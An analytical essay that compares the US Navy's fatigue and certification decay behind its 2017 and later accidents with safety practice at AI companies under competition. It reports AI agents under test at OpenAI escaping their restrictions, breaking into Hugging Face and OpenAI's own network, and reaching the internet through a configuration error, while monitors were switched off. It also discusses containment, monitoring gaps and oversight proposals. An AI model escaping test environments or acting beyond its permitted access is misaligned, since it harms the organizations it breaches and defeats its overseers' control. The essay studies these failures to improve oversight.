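Investigators also found the same conditions as in 2017 behind those decisions. Deck watchstanders told them they slept two to four hours between watches, according to Marine Corps Times (2025), although Navy rules called for seven and a half hours a day. They worked six hours on watch and six off, or 84 hours of watch a week, while the Navy's staffing model assumed 56. Some sailors had to choose between eating and sleeping. Several watchstanders worried about the carrier's speed but did not tell the officer of the deck, the navigator or the captain.

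The investigators named fatigue and schedule pressure as factors, and found that senior leaders had accepted some risks because of the high operating tempo. But the four root causes they listed all concerned how people had done their jobs: the officer of the deck's seamanship, the navigator's failure to guide him, poor teamwork on the watch, and a captain who had "abdicated his responsibility" for the approach to the Suez Canal. They also criticized the Besiktas-M for failing to hold her course and speed, but they had been unable to interview her crew.

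In its account of the collision, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed the bridge team and left out the pressure on the crew, mentioning neither fatigue nor the schedule. The investigators' recommendations went further and included mandatory watch schedules built around sleep, and examinations on the collision rules that used short answers instead of multiple choice. The change to the examinations is a sensible response to the weakness that the 2018 check exposed.

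The sleep reforms had also been slow to cover carriers. The surface force issued the 2017 fatigue policy, while carriers belonged to the commanders of the Navy's air forces. According to the GAO, by September 2025, seven months after the collision, the Navy had expanded its crew rest policy to specifically include carrier crews.

### The rest of the Truman's deployment

The carrier Truman and its escorts had gone to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook two of the carrier's jets for missiles and fired on them. One missile destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected, and another passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet.

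Investigators found that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks without an adequate response. The cruiser had spent almost 60 percent of her time at sea apart from the carrier, and Air Force Times (2025) quoted a member of the strike group who complained that they had rushed through a list in joint training, with no time to learn from mistakes. But the watchstanders had enough information and time to stop the attack. As in 2017, sailors failed to do something they were certified to do. According to Task & Purpose, investigators noted that the watchstanders had been trained and certified in backing one another up.

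The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group. Critics of the 2017 reviews had wanted this kind of admission from senior officers, and it would also have applied to the headquarters responsible for the ships in Japan in 2017.

AP reported that sailors aboard the carrier had described "a pressurized schedule and a culture of 'just get it done.'" That pressure contributed to two more losses. In one, in April 2025, a jet slid out of the hangar as the carrier turned sharply to avoid a missile. The jet's brakes had failed, and the bridge had not warned the sailors moving it. The deck was also unusually slippery because constant flying had prevented regular cleaning.

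In May a cable that stops landing aircraft failed, and another jet went into the sea. Maintenance workers had left out a part that held a connecting pin in place, and the pin worked loose over at least 50 landings before it broke. Each of those landings would have made the equipment look safe. Investigators named poor maintenance, too few people and weak training, and Fleet Forces Command acknowledged that high tempo had contributed to the strain. Crews carried on with neglected maintenance and faulty equipment, though the published accounts of the deployment don't describe a formal waiver like the ones in Japan.

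### Other accidents up to 2026

Tempo explains some other accidents poorly. The amphibious assault ship Bonhomme Richard burned for several days in San Diego in July 2020, and the Navy scrapped her. She had been under repair for more than a year, so her crew was not worn out by a deployment. Navy investigators blamed the ship's condition, the crew's lack of preparation, poor coordination with firefighters ashore and weak oversight, all of which are failures of readiness and discipline.

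In September 2024 the supply ship Big Horn ran aground in the Arabian Sea after her captain chose a shortcut through shallow water. Baird Maritime's *Probe reveals US Navy oiler ran aground in Arabian Sea* reports that nobody held the required navigation briefing and that the bridge team did not respond to alarms. Investigators blamed poor decisions and a failure to follow procedure. The article does not mention fatigue or operational tempo.

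On 11 February 2026, almost exactly a year after the Truman's collision, the destroyer Truxtun hit the supply ship Supply during a resupply in the Caribbean. Two people had minor injuries. The two ships were sailing side by side, as this work requires, with the Gettysburg on the Supply's other side, according to CBS News' *2 Navy ships collide in the Caribbean Sea, resulting in minor injuries*. The Truxtun had left Norfolk on 3 February, returned for an urgent repair and sailed again on 6 February, as The Independent's *2 US Navy ships collide in the Caribbean* reported. She was joining a large and fast-growing force near Venezuela.

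That timetable suggests a hurry, but it does not show that the crew was tired or unprepared. The Navy fired the captain 11 days after the collision, while it was still investigating (Ceder, 2026, *Navy fires commanding officer of USS Truxtun following collision with supply ship*). It gave only its usual reason, a loss of confidence, which does not explain what caused the accident.

Equipment and firefighting problems also continued. *Toilet paper and human error led to 11-hour USS New Orleans fire* (Ceder, 2026) reports that investigators could not establish exactly how the fire aboard the amphibious ship began, but found that the crew's mistakes and 100 boxes of toilet paper had made it worse. In July 2026, an engineering failure in the South China Sea left about 300 sailors on the destroyer Benfold without drinking water, working toilets or air conditioning, according to *US Navy destroyer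 spent 4 days without power in South China Sea* (Stassis, 2026).

### Did the reforms fade, or will a large fleet always have accidents?

The Navy recorded 11 accidents afloat and 16 involving aircraft in Class A, its most serious category, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. Ceder (2026), in *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*, reported that this was the worst year in a decade. This is limited evidence that the reforms did not last, because even if the risk had never changed, the latest of ten years would have about a one-in-ten chance of being the worst. The afloat count also includes more than collisions, and a fair comparison would have to account for how much time ships spent at sea.

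Counting only major collisions and groundings has the opposite problem, because there are too few of them. At the earlier average of 0.8 a year, the Navy would expect about six in the eight years from 2018 to 2025, or about three if the reforms had halved the risk. But with no improvement, it would still have a 12 percent chance of three or fewer, so eight years of accident records could be too little to detect even a very successful reform.

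The causes of accidents are better evidence of whether the reforms lasted than the totals are. The Truman's investigators found tired watchstanders, a ship behind schedule, doubts that went unspoken and leaders who accepted risk because they were busy. Davidson's team would have recognized all of these problems. But the investigators were looking at a ship that had already had an accident, and other carriers may have kept the same punishing watches without one. The surveys from 2020 avoid this hindsight problem because they covered officers and sailors from ships that had arrived safely, and those crews also slept very little.

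Those surveys also show that crews were already sleeping only about five and a half hours in 2020, well before the Houthi campaign, so it is hard to argue that rest improved after 2017 and worsened again when demand returned. The sleep reforms seem never to have fully taken effect, because the Navy changed the watch schedule much faster than it reduced the work or added sailors.

The changes to training and certification may have lasted better. They gave the Navy courses, simulators and a separate headquarters that a busy commander could not quickly cancel, and the later investigations don't suggest that it went back to approving lapsed certifications with a form. However, most of those investigations concerned ships based in the United States, so they provide little evidence about Japan. The best test there would be to compare the share of certifications that had expired, which the GAO reported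 in 2017, with the share in each year since, measured the same way.

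## Do AI companies show the same decay under competition?

The GAO could count expired certifications in Japan because the Navy had a written requirement, the date each ship had last met it, and records that auditors could inspect. Less evidence is available about AI companies. The companies publish their safety frameworks and some accounts of their own accidents, reporters publish what employees tell them, and a few independent researchers have studied the companies from the inside for short periods.

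The comparison also depends on what corresponds to what:

| Seventh Fleet | AI company |
| --- | --- |
| Commanders' requests for missions | Launch dates and rivals' releases |
| Readiness: trained crews, repaired ships, enough sailors | Time for testing, secure test environments, enough safety and security staff |
| Certification | The tests and safeguards that a safety framework requires |
| Waiver for a lapsed certification | An exception to the framework, or a rewritten threshold |

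The last row combines waiving a requirement with rewriting it. A Navy waiver left the requirement in place, so an auditor could still see that the ship had missed it. If a company rewrites a threshold, its models may meet the new one, leaving no lapse for an auditor to find. Rewriting a threshold is closer to the Navy's open decision in 2003 to end its course for new officers.

An AI company would show the same decay as the fleet in Japan if it repeatedly trained or released models without a required test because a launch was due, until its staff no longer thought of the test as required.

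### Testing time and rivals' releases in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the testing and linked the cuts to pressure to release models quickly. The reported cuts are the closest public parallel to the way the Seventh Fleet's missions displaced training. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That is plausible for tests a computer can run overnight, but less so for tests that require people to think of new ways to misuse a model.

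The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment.

The Navy's certification rules did not loosen when North Korea tested more missiles, so headquarters had to keep granting exceptions. OpenAI instead wrote a possible exception into its rule. This is more open than a file of mitigation plans, but it means the least careful company can give the others a reason to lower their standards. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has ever made such an exception.

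### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This commitment was comparable to a Navy certification requirement that could not be waived.

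On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post that day. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, governments had acted slowly on AI safety. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone, since the research organization RAND had judged the strictest level of security against theft "currently not possible."

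Competition was not one of the three, though the post complained that policymakers now put competitiveness first. Anthropic was more direct with reporters. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

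These are admissions, although they reached the public through the press. They are good evidence that competition played a part, but not of how large that part was, because a company may prefer to blame its rivals rather than its own ambitions.

One passage in the company's post describes a problem much like that of the Navy's crews in Japan, who could not complete their training before the next mission. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

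This is a good reason to rewrite vague thresholds but a weaker reason to give up the pause, because Anthropic wrote that it had handled unclear cases by applying the stricter safeguards anyway. The argument for dropping the pledge rests mainly on the claim that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone, but a pledge to pause until safeguards are ready only matters when they are not ready. The better defense is that a pause by one company would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. Anthropic also wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

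In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared." The risk reports must address any gap between the company's safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry. The mitigation plans in Japan also reported gaps, and they became little more than a formality. Unlike those plans, Anthropic's reports are public, apart from redactions, so outsiders can compare one with the next.

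Some early evidence suggests that Anthropic acts on the goals. It aimed to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that was at least as good as all the outside testers it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, though it had been only moderately confident of reaching the goal when it set it. However, the company graded its own work, and this is only one goal, which did not require it to hold back a model.

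Outside opinion was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many people who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. He thought press accounts that blamed competition left out a lot but did not seem wrong.

Whatever its merits, the rewrite was a decision that Anthropic announced and explained, unlike the loss of training time in Japan, which nobody had announced. Anthropic also left the earlier versions online, so anyone can compare them with the new one.

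### Tests that reached real organizations

According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed since July 2026 that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some of the models reportedly got onto the internet and into other organizations' sites, so far without significant consequences.

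The explanations were partly about how people had set up the tests. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals." The company later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Misconfiguration is an incomplete explanation even when it is true. The backward retaining pin aboard the Antietam helps explain why her anchor dropped late, but not why nobody checked the pin. A misconfigured test raises the same questions about who inspected the setup, how much time they had, and whether anyone was monitoring the test once it began.

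Similar trouble at four companies within a few months suggests a common cause, as did the Seventh Fleet's four ship accidents in eight months. The cause may be haste. It may also be that models everywhere had become better at getting out of test environments that used to hold them, in which case a company could have had an accident even if its precautions hadn't changed.

The reports may also have come close together because companies had started looking for problems. Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, as Axios noted in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Navy inspectors had likewise found many equipment faults that crews had not recorded. A jump in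 reported problems after a search is therefore not surprising, and it is weak evidence that standards had recently dropped.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's main public accounts are a technical report and a 26 August post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which contain admissions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a press account of the technical report, adds an important date in June.

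| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team saw an agent on an unauthorized message board and agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn what this meant |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
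| 5 July | An internal service had failed under heavy agent activity | Staff repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Staff began stopping the tests and opened a wider investigation |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, about six weeks after the first sighting and two weeks after the June alert. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

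The people who received the early warnings did not connect them. By the end of June some of OpenAI's staff knew about the message board, but the leaders dealing with the July outage did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. Similarly, the summary of the trainers' report had left out their criticisms of the Fitzgerald's crew.

OpenAI conceded much of this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," according to Axios, and it wrote in its post the same day that those signals should have triggered one.

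The decision on 27 June looks most like the Navy's habit of carrying on, because on-call staff received a warning, judged it tolerable and let the work continue. But this was a single decision, and the press account gives no reason for it. The staff may have been protecting a schedule, or they may have misread an unfamiliar alert. In its post, OpenAI blamed weaknesses in how it escalated warnings and did not mention a deadline.

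The company's remedies suggest what was missing. It said it was writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Responders to the most serious alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Before this, the people on call apparently had to justify stopping. Crews in Japan believed that their captain could not refuse a mission. An engineer who is unsure whether he may stop an expensive test is in a similar position, even if nobody has told him to keep it running.

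### Safeguards that covered other work

OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented the incident. It gives customers' versions of its models extra instructions and runs automatic checks on what the models try to do, but it switched both off for these tests to learn what the models could do without them. When it later measured how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure in this kind of test, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 with the customer version's setup.

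OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it to monitor many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. In its post, OpenAI estimated that its August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because it is based on the system OpenAI had after the incident, not the one available in early July.

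OpenAI's earlier statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), explains how the gap arose. The company wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its best models and their largest training runs. It had judged a test in a closed environment less dangerous.

The Navy's navigation certification similarly did not test whether a crew could track several ships at once. In both cases, a check existed but did not cover the task that went wrong. OpenAI had not yet extended the standard to these evaluations. This differs from decay, because the company does not seem to have monitored them properly earlier and then stopped.

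Money and computing power may still have influenced which evaluations OpenAI chose to monitor. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. If a company has a fixed number of chips, time they spend on monitoring is unavailable for research, much as a destroyer could not train in port and patrol at the same time. This gives managers an ongoing reason to monitor less. However, OpenAI did not say that it had left these evaluations out to save money or computing power, and it accepted the additional computing use after the incident.

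Outsiders have not been able to settle the question. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

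They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first sighting in May and the alert on 27 June came earlier. As a result, the independent evidence includes much more detail about the agents than about the employees. The Navy's investigators had asked watchstanders how long they had slept, what they had understood and why they had not called the captain. Nobody outside OpenAI has published answers to similar questions about its on-call staff. METR has since argued that independent investigators should be able to interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

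### Companies that slowed down

Competition has not worn down these companies as thoroughly as mission demand wore down the Seventh Fleet, or they would have kept going after July. Instead, OpenAI immediately barred its best models from running in its research network if they could execute code or use the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and safety.

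OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Axios reported on 26 August that the work was also delaying the release of Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out of the test environments, and it fixed the several they found.

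The September incident came about a month after the company announced its first pause and described its stronger defenses. The Navy's pauses after accidents usually brought only temporary improvement. A pause after an accident is therefore evidence that a company can stop, but not that it will keep to its standards once the attention has passed. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to resume. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood, which had found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, had not verified the repairs.

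Anthropic's slowdown in November is better contrary evidence because the company says no accident prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. It had already moved dozens of employees to security and safety work and planned to move more than 100 others.

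Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. But it suggests that Anthropic, like the Seventh Fleet's ships, had a large backlog of repairs while it was building and releasing models, and that it needed to slow down to deal with them.

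Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days as a general rule, which is roughly four to six times as long. Competition could explain the difference, because a long wait puts a company at a greater disadvantage if its rivals don't wait too. He said Anthropic might lengthen the period over time.

When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic's record, Amodei cited earlier examples of restraint, including delaying a model called Mythos, strictly filtering biological questions and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agreed that these choices had been expensive, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

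### Where the comparison with the Navy fails

The demand for ships came from people who could have withdrawn it. Pacific Command could have dropped an exercise, and the Secretary of Defense could have cut the whole list of missions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by contrast, have no common superior who assigns them work. If one releases a model early, the others can ignore the release but can't cancel it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls the commercial pressure toward lower standards "very real" and proposes a law that would limit the pace for every company.

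Amodei also described a pressure in the other direction. Some job candidates choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. A destroyer captain had no comparable help, because having a better-trained crew did not attract better missions. However, Amodei's evidence is his own hiring experience, and he runs Anthropic, which benefits from the argument.

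In one respect, the heads of AI companies have more freedom than the officers in Japan had. They choose their own launch dates, and the pauses of 2026 showed that they can move them. They also create some of the pressure they complain about. Amodei acknowledged that a company leading the field can pull others toward better practices but also speeds everyone up. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development outside the company, and a rival who heard that would have reason to hurry too.

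The consequences of refusing also differ. A commander who turned down a mission risked a complaint from his superiors, but the Navy would not run out of money. An AI company that waits may lose customers, employees and investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, so shareholders can now react to a delay within minutes. The shares rose about 8 percent on the morning it announced its slowdown. One morning's trading proves very little, but investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting.

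A larger difference is that the Navy had settled standards to erode. It had been operating ships for generations, and its certification requirements described skills that everyone agreed a crew needed. AI companies are writing their standards while the technology changes. Anthropic's policy archive lists eight versions of its policy published between September 2023 and May 2026, the last four of which took effect within about three months. Anthropic deliberately left the requirements for the most capable models largely undefined in the first version. Because that standard was unfinished, a decline from it is hard to measure.

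For the same reason, a changed rule may be a correction. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, just as a model seemed to be reaching the top of the framework's scale for hacking ability. The timing looks suspicious because a strict rule is hardest to keep at that point, but the changes OpenAI described at the same time would increase monitoring and strengthen isolation, and it was accepting delays to make them. The Navy, by contrast, loosened its rules in 2020 when it dropped the limit on continuous work that most ships had not been following.

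Comparing the old and new texts helps to tell these cases apart. A new rule is weaker if it permits something the old one would have stopped, whatever the stated reasons for the change. By that test, Anthropic weakened its policy in February, because the new version lets the company continue in circumstances where it had promised to pause. The change may still have been right, and the new policy added reports and reviews that the old one lacked.

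Safety can also fall behind without any rule changing. A destroyer's crew worked in roughly the same conditions from year to year, unless a shipyard replaced the ship's controls, as one did on the John S. McCain. AI companies make a comparable change every few months when they introduce new models. A test environment that safely contained last year's model may not contain this year's, so a company that tests as carefully as before is taking a greater risk. The common features of the 2026 incidents fit this explanation at least as well as they fit decay.

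The main limit on the comparison is how little outsiders can see. The evidence against the Seventh Fleet's system was a monthly count of expired certifications and the forms that captains had filed for them. No AI company has published anything like it. The frameworks describe what should happen before a company trains or releases a model, but they don't show how often a team asked for more time and did not get it, or how often a manager approved a test with part of its protection missing. Calvin complained that Anthropic's separate compliance framework had no binding provisions on models used only inside the company, which is where several of the incidents of 2026 began.

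In Japan, lapses were common long before anyone died, and the Navy's own staff had the figures. An AI company's staff may have similar figures, or they may have few exceptions to record, and people outside the company could not tell which.

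## Which safeguards against this decay could an AI company adopt?

Naval Reactors, the office that oversees nuclear propulsion in submarines and aircraft carriers, already had the authority that the captains in Japan lacked. Bayer and Roughead noted in the Strategic Readiness Review that the office can declare a ship unavailable until she is ready. They asked for a similar power for the service chiefs, the most senior officers of the armed services. The destroyers in Japan had no reactors, and nobody outside the fleet could hold them back when their crews needed training.

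### How Naval Reactors can hold a ship back

President Reagan set out the office's authority in an executive order (Reagan Library, 1982). One director runs the program in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, normally for eight years. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and the president must approve the appointment. If the director is a naval officer, the order calls for the rank of admiral, the same rank held by the fleet commanders who want the ships.

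The director sets and enforces the safety standards for the reactors, runs the training, and has a say in who operates them. The order does not mention keeping a ship in port, but that power seems to follow from these duties. Suppose a fleet commander needs a submarine at once and her reactor operators have just failed an examination. The director has no mission to carry out, so he loses nothing by insisting that they retrain. If the commander objects, the director can go to the head of the Navy, to whom he reports directly, or to the Secretary.

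The person in the job is also hard to remove. An eight-year term will usually outlast the complaining commander's, and the order lets the two departments' secretaries shorten it only if both agree. Congress has supported the arrangement in law. In December 2025 it replaced the provision with a similar one in another part of the US Code, according to CounselStack.

Naval Reactors is independent of the fleet's schedule. That independence addresses the particular weakness in Japan, where the people who judged a ship's readiness also needed the ship for missions. The office is not a neutral inspector, though, because the same director is responsible for designing the reactors, buying them and judging whether they are safe.

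### The Connecticut hits a seamount

The office's authority covers only propulsion. On 2 October 2021 the nuclear submarine Connecticut struck an uncharted seamount while submerged in a poorly surveyed part of the Western Pacific. The collision caused minor injuries to eleven people and put the submarine out of service for a long time, but it did not damage the reactor plant.

In *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object*, Rear Admiral Cavanaugh (2021) found errors in the USS Connecticut's route planning, watchkeeping and risk management, and thought that sound work in any one of the three could have prevented the grounding. The U.S. Pacific Fleet's *U.S. Navy releases command investigation into the USS Connecticut grounding* (2022) described the errors as "unit-level," which put the responsibility on the people aboard.

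The submarine's engineer, the department head responsible for her propulsion plant, was officer of the deck in the section that had the watch before the grounding. Strict training in one job was evidently not enough to protect the ship when the same officer did another. The Navy also had written navigation standards, having collected its guidance in a single manual in 2007 after another submarine, the San Francisco, ran aground.

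Outsiders had checked the Connecticut too. Cavanaugh found that the submarine's superior commands had followed all the rules in certifying it for deployment, and that its main watchstanders were qualified. Staff from its squadron and from the task force that directed it had evaluated those watchstanders only two months earlier. Yet the investigation described the submarine's leaders as "a particularly weak team," according to Janes. As with the destroyers in 2017, the certificates did not match the crew's ability.

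Some good habits from nuclear work may carry over to maintenance. The submarines that Navy inspectors examined before 2017 had far fewer faults in their navigation equipment than surface ships did, and a single grounding in badly charted water cannot show that nuclear discipline never spreads. But an AI company should not assume that strict control of one danger, such as model theft, will make its staff careful about another. In July 2026, OpenAI's monitoring covered its largest training runs but missed the hacking tests that went wrong.

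### A power to refuse, held outside the operating chain

An AI company's equivalent of Naval Reactors would be a person or small office that had no launch date to meet and could stop a training run, an internal test or a public release. To be effective, the office would need its own technical staff, a fixed term, direct access to the board, and the right to talk to any engineer.

Companies had parts of this by late 2026. OpenAI had begun writing rules on who could stop a test and who could approve restarting it. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September calls for a board committee, internal controls and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Directors are less tied to the launch schedule than managers, but they still answer for the company's commercial success and meet too rarely to decide whether a test in progress should continue.

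Outside evaluators who work inside the company every week can learn what staff consider normal, which an inspector on a short visit would probably miss. The METR and Redwood investigators had six days at OpenAI, after the damage had occurred. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match this.

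But observers can be present without having the authority to intervene. Trainers who rode the Fitzgerald in February 2017 recorded that its bridge team communicated badly, and the ship still went back to sea. Evaluators who can observe a test but not stop it are in the same position. They may also hesitate to criticize a company that can withdraw their access.

The Connecticut's internal safety check depended on its captain. Submarines have an operational safety officer, who keeps the records of past mistakes. According to Cavanaugh, that officer also independently assesses whether the ship is operating safely, but only "if desired by the CO," the captain. The captains who most need this assessment may be the least likely to ask for it. An AI company should therefore write down in advance the access its evaluators have and the authority of anyone who can refuse to proceed, in terms that the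 chief executive cannot change alone during a dispute.

OpenAI has also proposed safety cases before training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in particular conditions. Hospitals, railways and nuclear operators have long used them. The main benefit is that the people who want to start a project have to show that it is safe enough, whereas normally anyone who wants to stop it has to show that it is dangerous.

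A safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet, list the barriers that prevent this, and report what happened when a team tried to get past them. A reviewer could then challenge each step. But the company has to make the argument before the model exists, so it must predict what the model will be able to do. Safety cases can also become a formality, as the mitigation plans in Japan did, so they protect people only if reviewers sometimes reject them.

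Someone whose only job is to prevent accidents may also refuse work that is safe, because they get no credit for a useful model. A reasonable compromise is to let the chief executive or the board overrule a refusal if they do so by name, in writing, and with a copy to the outside evaluators. This would not have stopped a determined admiral in 2016, but it would have left a record of who had accepted which risk. Neither of the 2017 reviews could supply such a record.

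### Waivers with an owner, an end date and a limit

Every company that tests dangerous systems will sometimes need to waive a rule. The fleet's mitigation plans failed in three ways that better rules could have addressed. The headquarters that wanted the ship accepted the plan, so someone who does not benefit from a waiver should be responsible for it. Most of the lapses in June 2017 were at least five months old, so a waiver should end on a fixed date, and the work should then stop unless someone outside the project renews the waiver. Each plan looked tolerable alone, so the company should limit how many waivers are open at once.

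The U.S. Navy had a stricter rule for navigation equipment. According to the Navy's reviewers under Admiral Davidson, inspectors from the Naval Sea Systems Command would not certify a ship's equipment while a high-risk fault remained. If the ship had to sail first, she needed a formal departure from specification. The cruisers, destroyers and minesweepers in the reviewers' sample started with an average of six high-risk faults each and finished with none. Inspectors and crews fixed many of those faults together, so the figures are weak evidence of the crews' skill, but they suggest that people fix a problem faster when certification depends on it.

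AI companies have no comparable record of exceptions that outsiders can inspect. OpenAI itself decides when a rival's release justifies adjusting its own requirements. Anthropic must discuss gaps in its safeguards in its risk reports, but publishing a gap does not automatically set a deadline for closing it. An outside auditor could keep a list of exceptions for either company, recording when each began and who approved it.

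A company could get such an auditor through the voluntary White House accord. The accord has no legal force, so the company could drop the auditor when the findings were most inconvenient. Illinois has an audit law, which is better in this respect because a company cannot withdraw from a legal duty when a launch is late.

Either kind of audit depends on the standard the auditor uses. If the standard is the company's own safety framework, the company can pass by loosening the framework, so the auditor should also report every change that permits something the previous version did not allow. An audit can be accurate and still miss the danger, as the destroyers' navigation certifications did. A yearly audit is also too slow to catch exceptions that last two weeks, unless staff have to record each one on the day they grant it.

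### Would a 10 percent limit have stopped the ships?

If the Navy had adopted a rule in 2014 to halt new missions for its Japan-based ships whenever more than 10 percent of their certifications had lapsed, the rule would have taken effect by 2016, before either collision. By the Navy's count, the share not completed rose from 7 percent in 2014 to 38 percent in 2016.

The GAO's figures for the cruisers and destroyers rose from 7 percent in January 2015 to 37 percent in June 2017, which allows a rougher guess at the month. If the rise was steady, at about one percentage point a month, the figure passed 10 percent around April 2015, more than two years before the Fitzgerald's collision. The real rise was probably uneven, so the date could be off by several months.

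The timing affects how disruptive the halt would have been. In a hypothetical case, 11 ships each need ten certifications, 110 in all, and the limit allows 11 lapses.

| When the fleet stops | Lapsed certifications | Renewals needed to get back to 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just past the limit | 12 | 1 |
| At the June 2017 level of 37% | About 41 | 30 |

The limit is useful mostly because it forces the decision while the backlog is still small. If each renewal takes a ship one week, stopping early takes one ship-week, while stopping in June 2017 takes 30. A commander who stops early can train one crew and carry on, but if he lets the backlog grow, he has to give up a large part of his missions to clear it, which gives him a strong reason to postpone again.

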